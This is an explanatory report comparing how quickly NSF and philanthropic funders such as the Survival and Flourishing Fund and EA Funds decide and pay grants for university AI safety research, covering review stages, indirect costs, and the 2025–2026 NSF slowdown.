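# Fast philanthropic grants and slow NSF reviews in university AI safety research

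## Who funds university AI safety research, and what happens between an application and money in the account?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it concerns law and policy, and some is technical, such as work on alignment. Alignment means getting an advanced system to act as people intend. AI companies and non-profit institutes do much of this research. University labs also do some, and they depend on grants to fund it.

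In the United States, grants for university AI safety research come from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a small group of philanthropic funders. NSF, a federal agency that supports research across the sciences, sends most proposals to outside reviewers and aims to finish the process within six months. Some of the philanthropic funders can decide within weeks, so philanthropy is usually seen as fast and government as slow. It is harder to tell how large the difference really is and what a lab can do about it, partly because a lab still has to wait for the money after a funder approves a grant.

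### Who lives on a grant

A university lab consists of a professor and the people who work with them. The professor is usually the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it. The lab also includes PhD students, who receive a stipend while they train, and postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary research posts. Labs that run experiments on large AI models sometimes also employ engineers.

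The PI does not own the grant. Under the University of Texas at El Paso's *Employment Under a Contract or Grant*, a fairly ordinary policy, awards go to the university, and a job that depends on an award may not outlast it. Academics call such funding soft money. *Understanding faculty salaries*, a 2014 guide from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, describes the typical case as a postdoc on a one-year renewable agreement whose position may disappear along with the grant.

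Hard money is the university's own permanent budget, and it tends to go to professors. The University of Louisville's *Soft Money* policy, for example, reserves it for all tenured and tenure-track posts except some that predate 1978. So when one grant ends before the next begins, the PI normally still has a salary, while the postdocs and engineers may not. Many people across the sciences are in this position. In its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, NSF estimated that its activities in fiscal 2024 involved 41,500 graduate students and 5,500 postdocs.

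### The funders

NSF is by far the largest funder, although only a small part of its budget relates to AI safety. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, and the White House requested $3.96 billion for 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). NSF scientists called program officers manage the review of proposals and recommend which ones should get an award. In 2023 and 2024, NSF also ran a program specifically on AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), using both its own money and philanthropic money.

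The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants. According to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. These totalled just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. EA Funds belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and concentrates on early-stage projects, with grants typically below $150,000.

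The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Its main rounds use the S-Process, a method that combines several evaluators' judgements into one set of grants. It also offers Speculation Grants, early grants that one trusted evaluator can approve alone. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds. Several labs at the same university may apply if each has a distinct project.

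Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and by then it had helped them give away more than $4 billion. It is one of the richest funders of AI safety and also one of the oldest, having worked in the field since 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Some other funders are public, such as the UK government's Alignment Project, which had £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

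### From an open call to a new hire

A lab waits through six stages: the funder opens a call for proposals, reviewers read the proposal, the funder decides, administrators at the funder and the university settle the terms, the university opens an account, and the lab hires. The stages can overlap, and a funder may skip or shorten some.

A call is a funder's public invitation to apply. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days between announcing a call and collecting proposals, but a lab whose idea suits no current call may wait much longer for one that does. In February 2026 NSF planned to cut its calls from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). The agency's acting head, Brian Stone, said that the remaining calls would be broader. In August NSF opened 12 new ones worth over $1.5 billion. It is unclear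 whether these changes will help or hurt AI safety research. A broader call admits more kinds of project, but a lab then competes with a wider range of applicants, and the call may not mention safety.

Philanthropic funders differ in when they consider applications. EA Funds aims to keep the Transformative AI Fund open at all times. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also accepts applications all year but compares them only in rounds. A lab that missed the main deadline of 22 April 2026 had to wait for the next round, though it could still receive a Speculation Grant in the meantime.

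NSF first checks that a proposal follows its rules, and may return one that does not without reviewing its science. For most of the rest, a program officer finds at least three outside experts to judge intellectual merit (roughly, the quality of the research) and broader impacts (its possible benefit to society). The program officer considers their scores, but also what else NSF is funding, whether the project is a risk worth taking, and whether it would build up a new area, so even a proposal with only top scores can be rejected.

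A small philanthropic fund can manage with far fewer reviewers. The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on people who worked on grants alongside their main work in research or running organisations, as its outgoing managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Such reviewers may already know the subject and the applicant, which saves time but makes the result depend heavily on their individual judgement.

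At NSF, the program officer recommends an award or a rejection, and the division director normally approves the recommendation. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed adding senior political appointees to this stage across the government, with expert reviews serving only as advice. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) warned of less certain outcomes and possibly longer waits. NSF first planned to align its process with the proposal but dropped the plan for now, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

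After the division director agrees, the proposal goes to NSF's Division of Grants and Agreements, where staff review its business, financial and policy aspects. Only a grants officer there can commit the government's money, and NSF warns applicants not to treat budget discussions with a program officer as a commitment. For universities, this step generally takes up to 30 days, but it can take longer if the recipient has had no NSF award in the past five years or if NSF has to coordinate with a private funder. Philanthropic funders also have administrative steps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, pays out a round's grants some time after announcing them.

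The university then opens an account for the award. The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps* explains that almost all federal money arrives as reimbursement, so the university pays the salaries and bills first, documents them, and then claims the money back. When a federal award's account opens, the lab therefore gets permission to charge spending to the award rather than cash.

Hiring comes last and has its own paperwork. Southern Methodist University's policy, *Compensation from Sponsored Research Project Funding*, requires that a staff appointment on soft money have the provost's approval and then a formal letter from the dean. A PI can do some recruiting earlier, but it is risky to promise a job before the money is certain.

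### Gifts and sponsored awards

Much of what happens after the decision depends on whether the university classifies the money as a gift or a sponsored award. A gift comes from a donor who expects nothing significant in return beyond recognition and the use of the money as agreed. A sponsored award has a formal agreement with a statement of work, and usually a line-item budget, regular financial reports and a requirement to return unspent money. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (2022) sets out these criteria, and other universities use similar ones. Separate offices open the accounts for gifts and sponsored awards.

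Government money is always a sponsored award, so an NSF grant can never be a gift. Philanthropic money can be either, and the funder's wording doesn't reliably show which. According to the University of Michigan's *What Is a Sponsored Project or Gift?*, a document titled "grant agreement" may record a gift, and so may one that asks for unspent money back. But Michigan treats the money as sponsored if the work needs approval from a compliance committee, such as the board that reviews research on human subjects. An AI safety lab testing how well people can supervise a model might well need that approval, even if its funder is relaxed about the terms.

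Whether a grant counts as a gift is sometimes a matter of judgement. By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release their intellectual property openly. Michigan does not treat money as a gift if the donor gets rights to intellectual property. A duty to release it to everyone does not seem to give the donor such rights, but university staff still have to read the clause and decide. A plain gift should usually reach the lab sooner because there is less to negotiate and monitor.

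### Indirect costs

Direct costs are a project's own expenses, such as salaries, equipment and computing. Indirect costs are the share of a grant that the university takes for buildings and administration. Each university negotiates its indirect cost rate with the federal government. According to The Scientist, the rate at top research universities is often 60 to 70 per cent of direct costs. If it applies to all direct costs, $100,000 of research at a university with a 60 per cent rate costs a federal funder $160,000.

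Foundations usually pay much less. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10 per cent of the direct costs, not of the whole grant, so the same research would cost the foundation at most $110,000. A lab that asks for $100,000 in total and sets aside $10,000 for the university exceeds the limit, because $10,000 is about 11 per cent of the remaining $90,000.

A foundation's low indirect-cost rate leaves more of the grant for research, but it can create a problem inside the university. *Indirect Costs*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, requires foundation awards to carry at least 15 per cent on everything except capital equipment. If the funder's ceiling is lower, the lab has to recover the difference, for example by charging part of the professor's salary to the grant. On $100,000 of direct costs under a 10 per cent ceiling, the difference is $5,000.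 Stanford University applies its full rate to sponsored awards unless it has approved a waiver, and puts a separate infrastructure charge on gifts. A foundation grant with a low rate can therefore need internal approvals that a federal grant at the negotiated rate would not.

The federal rates are in dispute. The Trump administration tried to cap them at 15 per cent at several agencies, including NSF, but judges blocked the caps (Higher Ed Dive, *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*). Congress then barred agencies from changing how they reimburse indirect costs until 30 September 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*). The OMB proposal of May 2026 would instead favour institutions with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal.

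### Decision time and time to money

Decision time is the wait from submission, or from the deadline if that is later, to a yes or no. Time to money is the wait from submission until the lab can charge spending to the award. NSF's six-month aim applies to decision time, which ends when NSF can tell applicants whether it has declined their proposals or recommended them for funding. The grants office must still process the recommended proposals after that.

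An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A lab applies to two funders on the same day, the deadline for both, and both approve the application three months later. Funder A makes a gift, while Funder B makes a sponsored award whose terms take its lawyers and the university's all summer to agree on.

| | Funder A (gift) | Funder B (sponsored award) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab applies | 1 March | 1 March |
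| Funder says yes | 1 June | 1 June |
| Both sides agree on terms | 8 June | 1 September |
| University opens the account | 22 June | 1 October |
| Decision time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time to money | Just under 4 months | 7 months |

The two funders look equally fast if compared only by decision time. Decision time also leaves out any wait between applying and the deadline. If the lab had applied to Funder B on 1 February, a month before the deadline, the decision time would still be three months, but the time to money would be eight.

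Neither measure includes hiring. If the lab cannot advertise for a postdoc until the account is open, and the search takes four months, the postdoc would start in late October with Funder A's money and at the beginning of February with Funder B's.

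## How long does NSF take to decide?

According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), the agency decided 65 per cent of proposals within six months in fiscal 2021, down from 78 per cent in 2012. The measured time excludes the wait for a review to start and the paperwork after it ends, so labs wait longer than that for their money. Since early 2025, NSF has lost about a third of its staff and made far fewer awards, but it is less clear how much its decisions have slowed.

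### From submission to a signed award

A lab that wants to study how people can supervise advanced AI systems would probably apply to the main research call of NSF's computing directorate, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025). The call covers 11 programmes. None is specifically about AI safety, but one of them, Robust Intelligence, supports research on intelligent systems in complex, realistic settings. An award can be worth up to $1 million over up to four years, and NSF expected to make 400 to 600 awards a year from a budget of $280 million.

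NSF's first check of the proposal includes a limit specific to this call. Nobody may be a PI or other senior member on more than two proposals in any 12 months, and NSF returns any proposal over the limit without review. The lab names the most relevant program in the title and can also name others, in which case the program officers may review the proposal together.

The program officer then looks for reviewers. The lab must list everyone involved in the project so that NSF can avoid conflicts of interest, and the lab may also suggest reviewers or name people it would rather avoid. This step may be harder for AI safety than for older subjects. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, said the agency had trouble recruiting reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes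 to Merit Review*). AI safety fits both descriptions, and many of the people who know the subject well have worked with each other, so a program officer may have to rule some of them out.

In an ad hoc review, each expert sends in a written opinion separately. On a panel, the experts write reviews and then meet, in person or online, to discuss the proposals and advise the program officer. In fiscal 2021 the computing directorate sent 91 per cent of its proposals only to a panel, compared with 69 per cent across NSF, and each externally reviewed proposal received an average of 4.2 written reviews.

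A panel reads many proposals together, so one lab's proposal has to wait for the others. The program officer has to gather the proposals, find enough suitable experts who are free on the same days, and give them time to read. Newer rules may reduce these delays a little. Since 15 December 2025 NSF has required two outside reviews instead of three and made panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. In September 2026 the agency's acting head also promised to try other forms of review that could speed up decisions (Stone, 2026, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*).

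After the panel meets, the program officer decides what to recommend, and good reviews are often not enough to win funding. In fiscal 2021, NSF rejected nearly 1,500 proposals rated at least as high as the average funded proposal. After the division director decides, the lab receives an explanation and the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed.

NSF's grants office handles the last step for a successful proposal. NSF allows about 30 days for this step, but Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, found from internal documents that it took only ten on average in fiscal 2026. Most of the wait therefore comes earlier, while the program officer arranges the review and decides on a recommendation.

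### What the six-month target covers

Under NSF's computing call, the six-month period starts on the deadline, the target date or the day the proposal arrives, whichever is latest, and ends when the division director acts on the program officer's recommendation. A target date is a date by which NSF asks for proposals so that it can include them in the next review.

The six-month figure doesn't include any wait before the deadline or anything after the division director's decision. NSF warns that large or complex proposals, and those from new recipients, may take longer.

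NSF has never aimed to decide every proposal within six months. Its goal was 70 per cent until fiscal 2014 and 75 per cent in fiscal 2015, according to NSF (2016), its report on that year's reviews. Cobb reported that it was still 75 per cent in early 2026. Even when NSF meets this goal, up to a quarter of applicants wait more than six months.

### How often NSF meets it

NSF reports its decision times to the National Science Board, which sets its policies. The table combines NSF's report on fiscal 2015 with its digest for fiscal 2021. The published figures appear to stop after fiscal 2021. A fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

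| Fiscal year | Decided within six months | Fiscal year | Decided within six months | Fiscal year | Decided within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 76% | 2011 | 78% | 2017 | 71% |
| 2006 | 78% | 2012 | 78% | 2018 | 72% |
| 2007 | 77% | 2013 | 76% | 2019 | 61% |
| 2008 | 78% | 2014 | 72% | 2020 | 68% |
| 2009 | 61% | 2015 | 76% | 2021 | 65% |
| 2010 | 75% | 2016 | 77% | | |

For most of the period to 2016, NSF decided about three quarters of proposals on time. The exception was 2009, when the delays were partly deliberate. Congress had given the agency an extra $3 billion to help the economy recover, and NSF suspended its goal for decision times for nine months so it could hold proposals it would otherwise have rejected for lack of money. It later funded some of them.

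The decline after 2016 is harder to explain. A long government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 probably explains some of the drop in 2019, and the pandemic moved all reviewing online throughout fiscal 2021. But the share of proposals the agency decided in time fell from 72 per cent in 2018 to 65 per cent in 2021 even though the number it acted on also fell, from 48,321 to 43,606.

Some of the change may come from how NSF counts the time. The National Science Board attributed much of the fall in proposals to directorates that had dropped their deadlines. NSF counts from the same day for every proposal submitted to a deadline, but from the day each one arrives if a programme accepts proposals at any time. Any weeks a program officer spends collecting enough proposals for a panel then count towards the six months, so a programme could look slower even if its panels meet as often as before.

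The figures also do not show how long the remaining third of applicants waited in 2021, so a decision after six and a half months counts the same as one after fifteen. They combine rejections with recommendations for funding. Since NSF funded only 26 per cent of proposals in 2021, that year's figure mostly measures how quickly it rejects proposals. Successful labs could have waited a noticeably longer or shorter time than the average applicant.

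NSF's count includes RAPID and EAGER proposals, which are for urgent or exploratory work and usually skip outside review, but they can distort the figure only slightly. In 2020, when there were unusually many because of the pandemic, they made up about 3 per cent of the total. Even if NSF decided all of them within six months, removing them would lower that year's figure by only about one percentage point.

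The digest gives no separate six-month figure for the computing directorate, so a lab applying there has to rely on the agency-wide record, which may overstate or understate the directorate's speed. The directorate's workload fell from 9,150 proposals in 2018 to 7,247 in 2021, when it funded 24 per cent of them.

### How target dates add to the wait

NSF accepts proposals for its Future Computing Research call at any time but strongly encourages labs to submit by one of two target dates each year, the first Thursday in February and the second Thursday in September. The most recent was 10 September 2026, and the next is 4 February 2027. In August 2026, NSF's computing directorate opened only one call, Expeditions in Computing, which funds more ambitious research agendas (NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026)). It does not replace Future Computing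 Research.

The gap between the two dates is about five months from September to February and about seven months from February to September. A lab whose proposal is ready at a random point in the year waits an average of about three months for the next date.

The table compares two labs, one that submits on the September date and one that submits four weeks after the February date. It assumes that NSF reviews the late proposal with the September group, decides exactly six months after the target date, and then takes the full 30 days to process the award.

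| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab submits | 10 September 2026 | 4 March 2027 |
| Target date for the review | 10 September 2026 | 9 September 2027 |
| Division director approves | 10 March 2027 | 9 March 2028 |
| Grants office issues the award | 9 April 2027 | 8 April 2028 |
| Wait since submission | 7 months | 13 months |

If NSF counts from the September date for Lab B, it meets its six-month target in both cases, even though Lab B waits almost twice as long. A target date is less strict than a deadline, so a program officer may be able to fit a slightly late proposal into the current review. It would be worth asking before assuming a seven-month delay.

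### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

The federal government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 (Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026)). The shutdown began less than three weeks after the first September target date for Future Computing Research. If it only paused the work, a decision due on 11 March 2026 would have moved to 23 April. The delay could have been longer, since program officers returned to a backlog and would have had to reschedule any panels they had missed.

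The White House then delayed the release of NSF's budget, according to Garisto. This probably held up awards more than reviews, because a panel can meet before a program officer knows the budget, but it is hard to settle on a final list of projects without knowing it.

In February 2026, NSF also had only 65 per cent of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because people had accepted an offer to resign, although it planned to start hiring again (Cobb). By its own count, the agency evaluated about 40,000 proposals in fiscal 2024. If it kept receiving that many, each remaining employee would have about 50 per cent more work. Cheatham said that the restructuring, which removed layers of management, was meant to speed up decisions. It may, but it does not by itself replace the program officers who arrange the reviews.

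By September 2026, NSF was still down about a third of its staff and had gone 16 months with only an acting director, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026). In April, the White House had also dismissed the whole National Science Board, to which NSF reports its decision times, and the board's seats were still empty.

At a few universities, proposals were delayed after they had passed review. Garisto found that the grants office had held 33 proposals from researchers at Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, or their collaborators, for an average of 91 days, compared with the usual ten. A lab's proposal could have passed review within six months and the lab still have had no money three months later.

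On 9 April 2026, a note in NSF's database put future awards to the four universities on hold. Together they had won 218 new grants in 2024, but only 13 in fiscal 2026 by late May. NSF did not explain why. On 28 May it removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale, and it released a few grants to Duke and Harvard.

NSF has also cut off existing awards, including about 75 per cent of Harvard's research grants in 2025. A federal judge later ruled those terminations illegal. Unlike a slow review, a termination takes away money that a lab has planned around and may already be using to pay people.

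### Fewer awards

The clearest change is the drop in new awards. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 by 17 September 2026, two weeks before the end of the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The amount it had committed fell less sharply, from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion.

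The final total is probably not much higher. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, which tracks federal research funding, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants for the year. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, includes an earlier forecast of about 6,100 grants, which would be 46 per cent below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest total since the early 1980s.

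The cuts are uneven. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that astronomy awards fell by half but physics awards by only about 13 per cent. The computing directorate had made 474 new grants by 19 August, 43 per cent fewer than the average of 838 by that date in 2021 to 2024. That count comes from *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), a blog post by the grants company Granted, so it deserves some caution, but the drop is close to the overall decline.

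Labs that study AI policy have been hit harder than technical ones. The directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences had made 84 awards, about 11 per cent of its usual number, according to 文. Some were for research on AI and decision-making, but none were for political science or economics.

NSF can make fewer awards without taking longer to decide. According to 文, NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use, reportedly in large part for a new initiative in areas such as AI and advanced materials. NSF also used to often pay for long projects one year at a time. Now it mostly pays the whole amount at the start, and it has been paying off the remaining years of older awards too.

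Suppose a program has $1 million to spend this year and funds four-year projects that cost $250,000 a year. If it pays annually, it can start four projects, although it will need another $1 million in each of the next three years. If it pays each project's full cost upfront, it can start only one. The program officer could review every proposal on time and still reject three that the old method of annual payment would have funded. This drop in new projects should partly reverse once the program has fewer old commitments to pay.

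NSF has said little. In a statement that 文 reported, a spokesperson said the agency was investing in basic research in line with the administration's priorities and concentrating on longer and larger awards. The spokesperson did not directly answer a question about the money NSF had set aside. When Quinn asked why NSF was behind, a spokesperson replied but gave no information.

Delay probably also accounts for part of the drop, since a decision delayed past 30 September no longer counts towards that year's awards. But the number of awards doesn't show how large that part is. The six-month figures for 2025 and 2026 would be much better evidence. Without them, it is reasonable to think that the shutdown and the loss of staff have slowed decisions, but a 46 per cent fall in awards does not mean that decisions take 46 per cent longer.

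### Is "six to twelve months" a fair summary?

Up to 2021, about two thirds of applicants heard within six months, so "six to twelve months" overstated the decision time for most of them. It may be more accurate now. It works better as an estimate of how long the money takes to arrive, which is what a lab needs to know when it plans to hire. A proposal that arrives on the target date and takes the full six months to be decided becomes an award after about seven months, and the university still has to open the account. A proposal that just misses the February date can take more than a year.

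The range also assumes that the first proposal succeeds. According to NSF, PIs submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they receive. Widder puts the agency's recent funding rate at 19 per cent, down from 26 per cent in 2021. A PI can resubmit a rejected proposal only after substantial revision, so the lab can do little until it sees the reviews.

If the lab has to resubmit to Future Computing Research, its total wait depends on which target date it chooses first. If it applies in September 2026 and NSF rejects the proposal six months later, it has already missed the February date. It would resubmit in September 2027 and could expect an award around April 2028, 19 months after it first applied. If it first applies in February 2027, a rejection in early August leaves it about five weeks to revise the proposal for September. It could again expect an award around April 2028, but only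 14 months after it first applied.

The two-proposal limit can also prevent a lab from resubmitting on the next September target date, which often falls a day earlier than the year before. On a strict reading, a PI who submitted two proposals on 10 September 2026 could not submit another on 9 September 2027, because all three would be within the same 12 months. Waiting one more day should avoid the problem, since NSF accepts proposals after the target date.

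## How fast are the philanthropic funders?

A philanthropic funder may answer a university lab within a week or take most of a year. The Long-Term Future Fund has the best-documented record, with a median response of 29 days over 16 months, but it closed in August 2026 and its successor gave no figures at launch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a fast route and a slow one that takes about as long as an NSF review. Most of the other figures are targets, so it helps to know how well a funder has met past targets.

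### The Long-Term Future Fund

In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund decided on grants in three rounds a year. A new chair took over in February 2021 and pushed for rolling applications, so that anyone could apply at any time. She thought this brought in good projects that funders with fixed rounds would have missed.

Rolling applications also made the managers' work harder to organise. Most of them gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week alongside another job, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. Part-time managers can set aside a busy fortnight for a funding round, but when each applicant has a separate deadline, somebody has to be available all year.

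The chair assigned each application to one manager, who read it, checked references and often sent the applicant questions. Other managers then voted, and the chair and outside advisers reviewed the evaluation. Finally, the chair sent the decision, which could still depend on a legal review. When the fund was busiest, usually only one manager and the chair looked closely at an application, so the chair became a bottleneck.

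The fund's workload grew quickly. It received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, then received 878 and made 263 in the year to March 2023. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose philanthropic arm had supported a lot of AI safety work, collapsed in late 2022. More people then applied to the fund, each decision mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath.

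The fund promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response time was 29 days, close to the four weeks the fund called typical. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days.

A mean so far above the median suggests that a few applicants waited a very long time. If nine applicants in ten had waited 29 days, the tenth would have had to wait 279 days to bring the mean up to 54. The real delays were probably more spread out, and the mean and median cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of the worst cases. The chair called the mean very unstable, but she said that a small number of applications had taken a very long time and that the fund could not reliably answer urgent ones.

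Neither figure separates grants from rejections. A rejection needs no reference checks or legal review, so successful applicants may well have waited longer than the median.

### Later figures and complaints

In late 2023 or early 2024, the head of EA Funds replied to complaints with newer figures that cover all of its funds, not just the Long-Term Future Fund.

| Applications submitted in the last | Mean response | Median response |
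|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

The first row is almost no evidence of an improvement, because an application from the last 30 days cannot have waited more than 30 days. The figures included applications that were still open, and if EA Funds counted those by their age so far, a fund that had answered nobody would also show a mean of about 15 days. In the last row, the same fund would show a mean of about 45 days, so the mean of 25 days does suggest that EA Funds was deciding many applications fairly quickly.

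It is still a poor guide to the slowest cases, because it leaves out everyone who applied more than 90 days earlier. One critic suggested looking only at applications at least three months old, reporting how many still had no answer, and giving the wait for the slowest 5 per cent. That would have been much more useful to a lab deciding whether to rely on the fund. The closest comparison is a sister fund for building the effective altruism community, which had a median response time of 27 days (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*).

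The complaints were mostly about long waits and silence. One applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund waited four months and got no reply to emails. Another applicant, to EA Funds, waited almost three months and said the staff had asked for information already in a very short application. A third, who did get a grant, thought a few months was reasonable but that the application form had suggested a much faster answer. A lab can plan around a three-month wait if it knows about it in advance, but it may lose a postdoc if it expects an answer in four weeks.

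These people chose to comment on a critical discussion, so they probably had worse experiences than most. In EA Funds' own anonymous survey, applicants rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. But the head of EA Funds did not know what share of applicants had filled it in, and people still waiting for an answer may be less likely to do so.

EA Funds eventually changed the form to say that the funds aimed to answer everyone within two months and most people within three weeks, but were too busy at the time to meet these targets. It advised people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

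At the start of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund tried going back to rounds, partly to give applicants more predictable dates. Applications were due by 15 February, and the fund promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. Someone who applied at the deadline would therefore wait up to 44 days for a decision and about 74 days for the money. This was slower than the old median. The fund kept a fast track for urgent requests but warned that these were less likely to succeed.

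### The Transformative AI Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it because they wanted to spend their time on other work, not because it was slow. They had also grown tired of the legal complexity of some grants, especially those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time. Grants to university labs are usually simpler, so the fund's slowest cases may not show how long a lab would have waited.

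The managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the successor. They also moved almost all live applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them. A lab that applied before the closure should check whether its application is there, since it may need updating.

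EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026. The team aims to respond quickly and reliably but has deliberately set no target time yet. It said in the announcement that it did not want to publish numbers before it could stand behind them, and that responses would be slower in the first few months. It promised to include measured times in a future quarterly report and said the first report would appear before the end of 2026.

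There are good reasons to expect the new fund to be more reliable than its predecessor. It has a full-time head, and at launch it was hiring a second person to spend most of their time on grants. Full-time staff can answer emails and keep track of deadlines when people with 3 to 10 hours a week often can't. But the Long-Term Future Fund's record is weak evidence about a different team. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, takes a similar view of grant quality in *Effective Altruism Funds*. It had relied on the old fund for its recommendations after assessing it in 2023, but does not think that assessment applies to the new fund.

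Money may at first be a bigger limit than speed. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only six or seven grants near the top of its usual range. It hopes to raise much more, but until it does, a lab could get a quick answer and still be turned down for lack of money.

### Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses one application form for both of its routes. A lab that submits it automatically requests a Speculation Grant and enters the next S-Process round.

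About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants, each from a budget of typically $400,000. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), approval can come as soon as one week after the request. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In the best case, the money would reach the university about five weeks after the lab applied, and the university would then open an account.

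However, Speculators don't have to decide by a particular date. Some may wait until after the next round's deadline so that they can compare all the applicants. For the 2026 main round, a Speculator could approve a qualifying grant until 6 May. A lab that applied in early October 2025 could have heard within a week or waited seven months.

The fund's way of refilling budgets may encourage some of this waiting, because it rewards Speculators for choosing well but gives them no extra reward for choosing quickly. After each round, evaluators judge how valuable the early grants were, and the Speculators who made the best ones get more to spend. In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. The evaluators later decide that it was as valuable as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, has chosen to give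 back three times that value, so Alice gets $99,000 and now has $249,000. If the evaluators had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended up with $180,000.

The early money counts towards whatever the lab later wins in the round. If the round recommends a total of *Z* dollars and the lab has already received *Y*, it gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). Suppose a lab has a Speculation Grant of $80,000. If the round recommends $200,000, the lab receives another $120,000. If the round recommends only $50,000, it receives nothing more but keeps the $80,000.

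A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Applications without one rarely reach the evaluators, so this figure does not show how likely an applicant is to get a Speculation Grant.

### The S-Process

The evaluators in an S-Process round are called Recommenders. The 2026 main round had 12 of them, including three for projects on freedom and three for projects on fairness. The fund set these dates:

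| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Last day to apply | 22 April 2026 |
| Last day for a qualifying Speculation Grant | 6 May 2026 |
| Fund expects to announce recommendations | September 2026 |
| Fund expects to pay the grants | After the announcement and before the end of 2026 |

The Recommenders skim every eligible application and study some closely. They then enter estimates of how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. This usually falls as a grant grows, because the first $100,000 for a lab might pay for a crucial experiment and the next $100,000 for something less important. Software combines the estimates by letting the Recommenders take turns funding the best opportunity left on their own lists.

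For example, suppose two Recommenders each have $200,000 to direct in steps of $100,000. Both rank a first $100,000 for Lab X highest, then a first $100,000 for Lab Y, then a second $100,000 for Lab X. The first Recommender funds Lab X. The second sees that Lab X already has its first $100,000, so she funds Lab Y. The first then gives Lab X its second $100,000, and the second funds the fourth choice on her list. The real process uses smaller steps and also accounts for how much the funder trusts each Recommender.

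This method slows decisions. How much a lab receives depends on what every Recommender thinks of it and of all the other applicants, so the software can't give a final answer for any lab until every Recommender has finished. Recommenders can change their numbers until the end of their last meeting, so even a lab that they all like has to wait for the rest of the round.

The fund says that a round takes six to eight months, and that evaluation may take up to three to five. It planned to announce the 2026 results in September, though it is not clear whether it did. If it did, a lab that applied on the last day waited just over four to just over five months for a decision. The money could arrive as late as the end of December, more than eight months after the deadline. An NSF award takes about seven months when the agency meets its target, so a lab may hear from the S-Process sooner than from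 NSF but receive the money later.

There is little evidence from applicants about how long past rounds took. Manifund, a platform that funds small projects, once reported waiting about five months for a $90,000 grant, compared with two or three months in earlier years. Manifund thought the fund was unusually slow because it was changing its procedures. This is only one applicant's experience, but the expected wait in 2026 was about the same.

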